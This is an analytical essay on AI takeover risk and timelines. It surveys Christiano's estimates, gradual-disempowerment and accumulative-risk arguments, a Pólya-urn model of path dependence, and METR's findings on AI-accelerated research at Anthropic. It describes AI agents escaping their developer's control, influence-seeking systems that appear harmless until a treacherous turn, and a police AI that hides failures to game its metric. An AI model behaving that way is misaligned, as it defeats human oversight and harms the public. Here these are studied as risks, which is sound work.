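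By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave his new estimates as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate that, if nothing slows development, there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

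If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, its chance at full speed must lie between 10% and 33%. So Christiano must think that superintelligence, once it exists, has more than a 30% chance of leading to a takeover before the year ends.

His main worry is the automation of AI development. He described a scenario to Patel in which AI agents escape the control of the company that made them, spread widely and become more powerful than the state. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises this scenario. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

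Two developments seem to have influenced Christiano. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. In a Toronto lecture covered in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026), he argued that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He admitted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

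Christiano also thinks it would be hard to slow down halfway through an intelligence explosion, because a rival could steal the models or the methods and continue. He told Patel that very unsophisticated intruders had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He says few people share this view. If he is right, the last good opportunity to slow down may come before anyone has built a superintelligence.

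### Continuous progress that looks like a break

Christiano may still be a gradualist, since he still argues by extending trends. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the world Christiano describes is, apart from the timing, very close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. But the same post quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. The most natural reading is that he still expects each system to be only somewhat better than the last, but now thinks the steps may come so quickly that they look like a sudden jump to everyone outside the companies.

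He does seem to have given up something, at least in the one-in-three case. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one, and he treated output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. Suppose output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. It would then have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years. A superintelligence that could overthrow a government in late 2027 would almost certainly arrive before the economic boom he had expected to come first. Yudkowsky had always expected this order, because he thought regulation and slow institutions would hold economic growth near its trend until AI was powerful enough to get around them.

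The barometer can fail without a jump in the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and notes that the AI part can grow for a long time before it affects the total much. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth. The first twelve months in which output doubles begin just after the end of the second year, when output is only about a quarter higher than four years earlier. By Christiano's 2018 test this is a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

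He had also always left some room for being wrong. He gave slow takeoff 70%, which left 30% for fast takeoff, and his new figure for superintelligence within a year is about one in three. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that his view has stayed the same, but they make the change look smaller than the headlines suggest.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), from late November 2026, featured Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower change. Patel asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as around 20%, and in the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

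Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company's computing power stays fixed and its supply of outside data roughly fixed, but better AI systems find more efficient ways to use both, which produces still better systems. Erdil doubts that this loop would continue through the many orders of magnitude needed to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that progress would accelerate a lot. He also expects the faster progress to remove weaknesses of current AI, such as needing so much data to learn.

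The gap is smaller than it sounds. A 20% probability is odds of one to four, and 50% is even odds, so a single piece of evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. From 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference isn't huge and that civilisation needs a plan that makes sense on either estimate. They also agreed that antagonising China is a mistake if a good outcome will require a global treaty.

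They disagreed more about how AI systems would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's suggestion that he expects everyone to die within a few years. He said that misaligned AI would probably be in charge by then unless companies slowed down substantially, and such a takeover could leave people alive. The two outcomes are very different, but either might be permanent.

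### When one premise fails

Each extra premise makes the full conclusion less likely. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that AI automates research is 70%, and the chance that capability also outruns institutions is 49%. The chance that somebody or something can also overpower everyone else is 34%, and the chance that its aims then persist is 24%. On these numbers, a sceptic could reject the full conclusion and still put the chance of a takeover at about one in three.

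| If this premise is false | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | People build dangerous AI more slowly and still have only one chance to control it |
| Capability outruns institutions | Several rivals develop powerful AI over years or decades, in a critical juncture with no single decisive date |
| Someone can overpower everyone else | Society changes very quickly, but no one person or system controls the result |
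| The winners' aims persist | A takeover does great harm, and later generations undo it |

Williams (2026) makes a similar point in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, though he has some sympathy with the sceptics. He splits the view that superintelligence is imminent into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society, each of which combines a direction with a speed and scale. He thinks the sceptics' best arguments show at most that the speed and scale are wrong. He also notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI achieved one in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust confident scepticism about capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system could defeat a government.

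The claim that a few months will settle everything depends on the speed and scale of the change. If capability rises over fifteen years instead of one, governments can pass several rounds of laws, rivals can copy one another, and people can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe. The direction of change may be the same, but one small group would not have to make all the decisions within a few months.

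The argument also does not always need the premise about lasting aims. Bostrom needed it because a singleton has to keep its goals to shape the far future. But if an AI kills everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the loss is permanent even if the AI's goals later change.

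## The case that gradual change can still become permanent

The philosopher Toby Ord has written that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. If Ord is right, anybody who doubts that AI will bring a decisive moment should also doubt that it will bring an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes Ord and disagrees with him in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She thinks AI could ruin humanity's future through a long series of smaller harms, none of which would look decisive at the time.

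Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, where one abrupt, large-scale event causes the damage. In "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers a permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, people can't tell real news from fabricated news, and automated trading has made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Without the earlier disruptions, society would presumably have recovered from the same attack.

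This story still ends suddenly, but the attack is a tipping point and not a critical juncture, since another shock could have had the same effect. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without dooming humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but not that it would last, since most economies recovered within a few years.

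In some accounts, gradual change becomes permanent without a triggering event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with a critical event at the end, but its worked example has no such event. In the example, AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Such a decline would be harder to notice in time because nobody could identify the day it went wrong.

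### Getting what you measure

Christiano described such a slide in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably not come from a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

Christiano started from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and see which ones work. If you want to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, there is no quick result to check. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints would at first reduce crime, but eventually the easiest way to reduce complaints further might be to hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complicated,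 choosing the measures would become too hard for unaided people, and they would hand that over to trial and error too.

Experts might disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might never be a point when most people agreed that the world had gone badly wrong.

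The second half of his essay adds a more dangerous possibility, which resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn but involves many systems. Training might produce systems that seek influence. They would be useful and look harmless until society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a cascade of failures. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might give an order one day and find that the automated army doesn't follow it.

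Christiano's slide could be quite short. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman argued that the intermediate stages were unstable. If people still had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to fix the problems, and if they had lost the power to fix them, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that people's ability to steer would probably get worse quickly, and guessed that the gap before an outright robot takeover might be about a year. He had concentrated on this stretch because he thought it contained the last moments when people could still have prevented disaster. So even the best-known gradual account includes a short period in which choices matter unusually. (His median expectation was that people would avoid the catastrophe altogether.)

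### When nobody needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a scenario in which even less has to go wrong, since no AI has to plot anything and each may do exactly what its operators ask. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests, at least roughly, and attribute this partly to voting and consumer choice. The larger reason, they think, is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people.

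In the US economy, people mostly make things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work instead, people lose the wages that let them influence what firms produce. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and individuals have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI will soon have. The early signs could be encouraging. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

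Culture has always depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on, so an ideology that badly damaged its communities tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep a harmful idea going even as it damaged human communities. People might still produce a lot of art but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence within the states around them.

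States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would depend on its citizens even less, and its automated police would be much less likely to refuse an order.

If people used one of these systems to repair another, for instance by voting for generous payments when wages fall, Kulveit and colleagues think the burden would shift onto the state. People who live on state payments have lost their leverage as taxpayers, and the state has gained leverage over them. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

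The change might then be permanent because people would have lost the usual means of undoing it. Earlier regimes could do terrible things, but they relied on people and eventually broke down if they failed to meet basic human needs. Christiano gave a similar reason in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the combined system could stop anybody who tried to take the work back.

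The argument is weakest where it infers that people who become economically unnecessary will also become powerless. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to upset them. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and retired people live among judges, soldiers and taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves. These cases suggest that people can keep power without being economically necessary if strong institutions already protect them and other people run those institutions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will eventually run the institutions as well.

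The argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Even if the sceptics are right that takeoff will be slow, the replacement of human labour and the growing reliance on AI's judgement could each still be a point of no return.

### How institutions change without a rupture

Political scientists have debated for decades whether major change requires a decisive moment. Many used to explain change as the result of critical junctures separated by long stable periods. In *Introduction: institutional change in advanced political economies*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) criticized scholars of rich democracies for often understating how much was changing or treating every change as a small adjustment that kept the old system going.

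The British House of Lords is a good example of a change such scholars could miss. As Mahoney and Thelen recount in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the early Labour Party wanted to abolish this chamber of aristocrats but never did, despite several opportunities. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties, a change that no single reform had produced.

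Streeck and Thelen listed forms of gradual change, and later researchers have mostly used the four below. The displacement example comes from a blog post on welfare states, *Characterising institutional change* (2011). The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Form | What happens | Past example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new elements to an institution and leave the old ones in place | Members appointed for life joined the hereditary members of the House of Lords in 1958 | A benefits office gives its officials an AI adviser, and over the years they stop overruling it |
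| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world has changed | The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years after 2009, while prices rose by about half | The law still requires a person to review every decision, but AI now makes thousands an hour |
| Conversion | People turn existing rules to a new purpose | Congress passed the Sherman Act against business monopolies in 1890, and in 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a union's boycott | A government buys AI to find tax fraud and later uses it to watch its opponents |
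| Displacement | A marginal arrangement gradually takes over from the dominant one | Free-market ideas already had a minor place in many economies before governments gave them a leading one in the 1980s | Companies settle more and more disputes through AI arbitration, until courts hardly matter |

Drift is probably the most worrying of these for AI, because it can happen without anyone doing anything. A good rule about human oversight can lose its benefit if the legislature that passed it never updates it.

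Béland and Powell report the criticism that labels such as drift and layering often describe a change without explaining why it happened. We therefore can't use the labels to predict which changes will last. Lasting change may be uncommon. Mahoney and Thelen note that important parts of the research treat lock-in as rare, and they argue that institutions survive only while their beneficiaries keep working to maintain them. President Suharto of Indonesia stayed in power for decades by building one coalition after another, but in doing so he weakened the organisations that might have saved his regime at the end. Capoccia finds that the people in charge of an institution can sometimes channel, delay or prevent gradual change, for instance by controlling the timing of reforms.

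This research supports the claim that small steps can transform an institution, but not that the resulting loss would be permanent, since a future government could easily transform the House of Lords again. The case for permanence also needs something like Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who would want to reverse the change no longer can. Permanently loyal AI supporters could also spare a regime the constant coalition-building that Suharto needed.

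### An urn with no decisive draw

Path dependence implies that early steps can matter very much even if no single step settles the outcome. Rixen and Viola complain in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* that scholars use the term to mean many different things, but a toy model named after the mathematician George Pólya gives it one exact meaning.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then has two reds and one blue, so the next ball is red with probability 2/3.

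The share of red balls moves around a lot at first and then settles, but it could settle anywhere. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. For any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely. So before the first draw, the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its variance, a measure of uncertainty, is 1/12.

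Suppose that r of the first n draws are red. The share of red balls is then (r + 1)/(n + 2). Since r is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, its variance is n(n + 2)/12, and the variance of the share is

n(n + 2)/12 ÷ (n + 2)² = 1/12 × n/(n + 2)

The current share is always the average of the final shares still possible, weighted by their probability. So the first n draws remove, on average, a fraction n/(n + 2) of the initial variance in the final share.

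| Number of draws | Part of the variance settled so far | Part settled by the latest draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 17% |
| 10 | 5/6 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 50/51 | 0.02% |

No single draw is decisive. Even if the first ball is red, blue has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the majority. But on average, the first draw settles as much of the outcome as all the draws after the fourth combined. If the AI transition worked like this, it would be gradual and no single choice would settle it, but the early years would matter far more than the later ones, and nobody living through them would notice anything unusual.

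The economist W. Brian Arthur, who also devised the example of the cars on the island, connected this sort of process to technology in a 1989 paper. In his main model, two technologies each become more attractive as more people adopt them. People arrive in a random order with different tastes, and once one technology gets far enough ahead, even those who would naturally prefer the other choose the leader. Unlike the urn, Arthur's market has a moment after which the result is certain. But the customer whose choice makes the lead large enough is no more important than the earlier customers who built it.

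The most important difference between real transitions and the urn is that nobody can take balls out of the urn, whereas governments can overrule a process that has been running for a long time. Britain's railway companies fought a "gauge war" over the distance between the rails until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard. These changes were expensive, but they show that a path-dependent process can be reversed if somebody outside it has the power to intervene.

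Gradual disempowerment would weaken that outside power with every step. This is worse than anything in the urn, because the longer people waited, the more they would have to undo and the less able they would be to do it.

### Resistance, and the fear of superintelligence

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks these accounts make people far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he examines the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He finds many feedback loops that make things worse, but hardly any in which people object, organise and slow the process down.

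He has historical reasons to expect such resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI and tried to corrupt the data it learns from, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules about its use. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals". Some people may also grow attached to AI companions while others feel that AI is limiting their freedom and rebel against it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that disempowerment would be global, but he doubts this because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

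Jedlička's criticism isn't entirely fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they explain why that might be difficult. His oldest examples also support their argument as much as his own. He admits that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Britain's factories kept their machines.

The screenwriters are a better example, because their 2023 strike won contract terms on how studios could use AI. It worked because the studios needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues think the same kind of dependence protects people in general, which means that resistance works only while the dependence lasts. A strike may win lasting protections while employers still need the strikers, but may win nothing if it happens ten years later. Jedlička is probably right that the transition will be much rougher than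 the gradual accounts suggest, but whether that changes the outcome depends largely on how early the disruption comes.

Jedlička also argues that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden break in society before anyone builds it, or even if nobody ever does. He calls this the "social singularity". It would work like a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Belief in superintelligence could also prevent it, if frightened people stopped its development. To count as a social singularity, the reaction would have to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed regulation wouldn't qualify.

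People have already acted on such an expectation in a small way. Someone close to DOGE remarked that firing government experts didn't matter because AGI would soon replace them. A larger example might be a decisive moment of a kind that neither the sceptics nor their opponents usually discuss. Even if the technology improved smoothly, spread slowly and never became superintelligent, one year of political upheaval could determine who controlled it for decades. Jedlička acknowledges that the upheaval might not favour the protesters, because a government that suppresses a revolt can emerge stronger.

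This idea is hard to test. Jedlička says that nobody can predict the timing or character of such a break, and that revolutions often surprise even their participants. This unpredictability is a good reason to be less confident in any forecast of smooth change, but it doesn't make any one year more likely than another.

### One large change after another

The AI transition could also consist of several large changes in a row, rather than a single break or a smooth slide. Genewein and colleagues expect this partly because AI might keep accelerating after AGI, but another of their arguments holds even if the best systems stop improving. They estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

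Genewein and colleagues call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". As one example of what AI can already do, they cite finding and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Such an ability affects the world when only a few companies can afford it, and again, probably quite differently, when almost anyone can. They caution that costs may fall more slowly, for example if AI companies use most of the new computing power for research. But on their account, the arrival of an ability and the point when it becomes cheap are separate upheavals, perhaps many years apart.

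If there are several upheavals, their order matters. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, so institutions much like today's have to deal with it. In a "turbocharged economy", AI speeds up growth and research first. By the time AGI arrives, society has had practice with powerful AI, but it may also have mass unemployment and different people in charge. In the third sequence, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, which could leave them much better prepared for what follows or much easier to manipulate.

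Forethought thinks that people who plan for AI pay too much attention to the silent explosion. Like Christiano in 2018, it expects weaker systems to cause a lot of change before AGI arrives. It adds that only people alive before the first transformation can influence it, while later people can work on the later ones, probably with a great deal of help from AI.

The urn illustrates a version of that point, but Forethought also points out that small transformations will tend to come before big ones. In the urn, every draw adds one ball, whereas an intelligence explosion would be like a hundredth draw that adds a thousand. There would be 101 balls in the urn by then, so whichever colour came up would make up more than 90% of the total, regardless of the earlier draws. The first 99 draws would still affect the odds of each colour coming up, but they would no longer come close to settling the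 result.

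## Whether automating AI research produces a sudden jump

An intelligence explosion would be that hundredth draw, so the argument depends heavily on whether one is likely. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that AI already helps people build better AI, but they disagree about what happens as it does more of the work. As Bostrom's formula implies, the outcome depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

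### A loop and its doubling times

A simple model of the software-only singularity that Erdil and Kokotajlo debated assumes that AI does all the research and that the company running it gets no more chips. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. A high r means good ideas are still fairly easy to find.

For quality to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one, but the software doing the research is now twice as good and works twice as fast. So each doubling takes

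2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | about 20 months |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | just under 4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | just over 7 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | more than 500 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. When r is 2, the tenth doubling takes only about eight days, which is what people usually mean by an explosion. When r is 0.5, the loop fizzles out almost at once, even though AI does all the research.

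In the very long run, r = 1 separates these two outcomes. But in the rows just above and below r = 1, the time needed for a thousandfold improvement differs by only about three years. Proving that r is slightly more or slightly less than 1 therefore wouldn't establish whether progress will be sudden or slow.

### Chips, people and data

AI research needs staff and chips as well as software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this research as a network in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when no one adds staff or chips.

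In the simple model, software that is 1% better does 1% more research. If a shortage of another input creates a bottleneck and limits that gain to 0.5%, r has to be above 2, rather than 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last.

A shortage of chips for experiments could slow automated AI research, since researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. A shortage of people could slow it too. If humans must do a tenth of the work no faster than before, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI gets. Cunningham and colleagues add that good data might run out, though they cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms also make data go further. They also describe a loop that speeds up progress, in which AI raises economic output and the extra money pays for more chips and data.

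These elasticities can change, so a loop might accelerate for a while and then hit a bottleneck. The resulting growth spurt could still be large enough to matter a great deal.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure was 9%. Over ten points, 15% a point would make research about four times as productive, while 9% would make it about 2.4 times as productive. They concluded that AI hadn't yet reached the threshold, but they also found that the figure had been rising and didn't rule out that AI would reach it in the near future.

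The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Progress gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, he argues, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. His chart of the loop's strength draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures suggest that less than a doubling would be enough. The two estimates are too far apart to rely much on either.

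Naam also argued that nobody was seeing signs of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published evidence that progress at one company had roughly doubled in speed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has had at this loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment.

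Its conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The details leave a lot of room for argument:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
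| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the METR team wasn't unanimous, and that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

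Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anybody looking only at public models could argue that progress took a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise continued at the same rate. METR could also include models that Anthropic had never released, dated from the day most employees could use them. With those models included, a lasting change in the trend looks more likely than a single step.

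The trend could have sped up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR accepted that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In multiplicative terms, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use when they say Anthropic is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

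The 80% is hard for anybody else to check. Anthropic could redact whatever wasn't already public, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The doubling is probably more trustworthy than the 80%, because the published index gives it some independent support, while the case for the 80% depends mostly on METR's word.

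Anthropic's position was close to METR's. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

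### Ten times the labour, twice the progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic assessment.)

AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress, for a total of two. To double that total without faster growth in computing power, software would have to contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast. But software research also needs computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the speed of software progress takes about nine times the labour. Cotra's own range at this stage is four to nine times. The faster pace then uses up the easy ideas sooner, and her final,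 very uncertain guess is ten times the labour.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar number. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people are often bad at judging how much a tool helps them. Kwa (2026), writing for himself and not for METR, started from measured output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. He accepted that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but every productivity model he tried implied that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

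Cotra takes the tenfold figure as a sign of how powerful AI labour has become, and expects it to compound as the models improve. She says that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A sceptic could argue from the same figure that if a tenfold rise in labour only doubles progress, something else is holding it back. On the assumptions above, reaching four times the old pace would require software to improve seven times as fast and labour to rise about 49-fold, even before ideas get harder to find. A company couldn't realistically hire that many people, but the increase might be feasible if the labour is software that gets better and cheaper every few months. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't settle the argument. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration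 over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the news site Decrypt. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the lab put that down to more computing power and organisational investment.

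This is good evidence that a company can use AI to write most of its code without an explosion following. It doesn't contradict METR, because the two companies may be using AI differently, and each measured itself on its own index. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with some companies having sped up much more than others.

A steady index is also only limited reassurance, because it doesn't measure how much progress depends on AI. If Naam is right that companies need better AI just to keep up the pace, steady progress at Google DeepMind might already depend heavily on AI.

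The lab's own account has also changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. People use that term loosely, and an interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, but the October finding is now an unreliable basis for scepticism.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

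METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and the sceptics' best argument is that research mostly isn't well specified. Companies train AI by letting it attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works very well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics. It works less well when success is vague and takes months to appear, as it does in choosing a research direction.

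Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. Their CRUX project gives AI agents long, messy assignments, including open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the agents produced. This one round of rejections shows that agents couldn't do this work in 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027. The project will repeat the tests as models improve.

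METR has found a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measure, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. In the original version, that length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is a normal part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result bears directly on whether AI could soon do the whole job.

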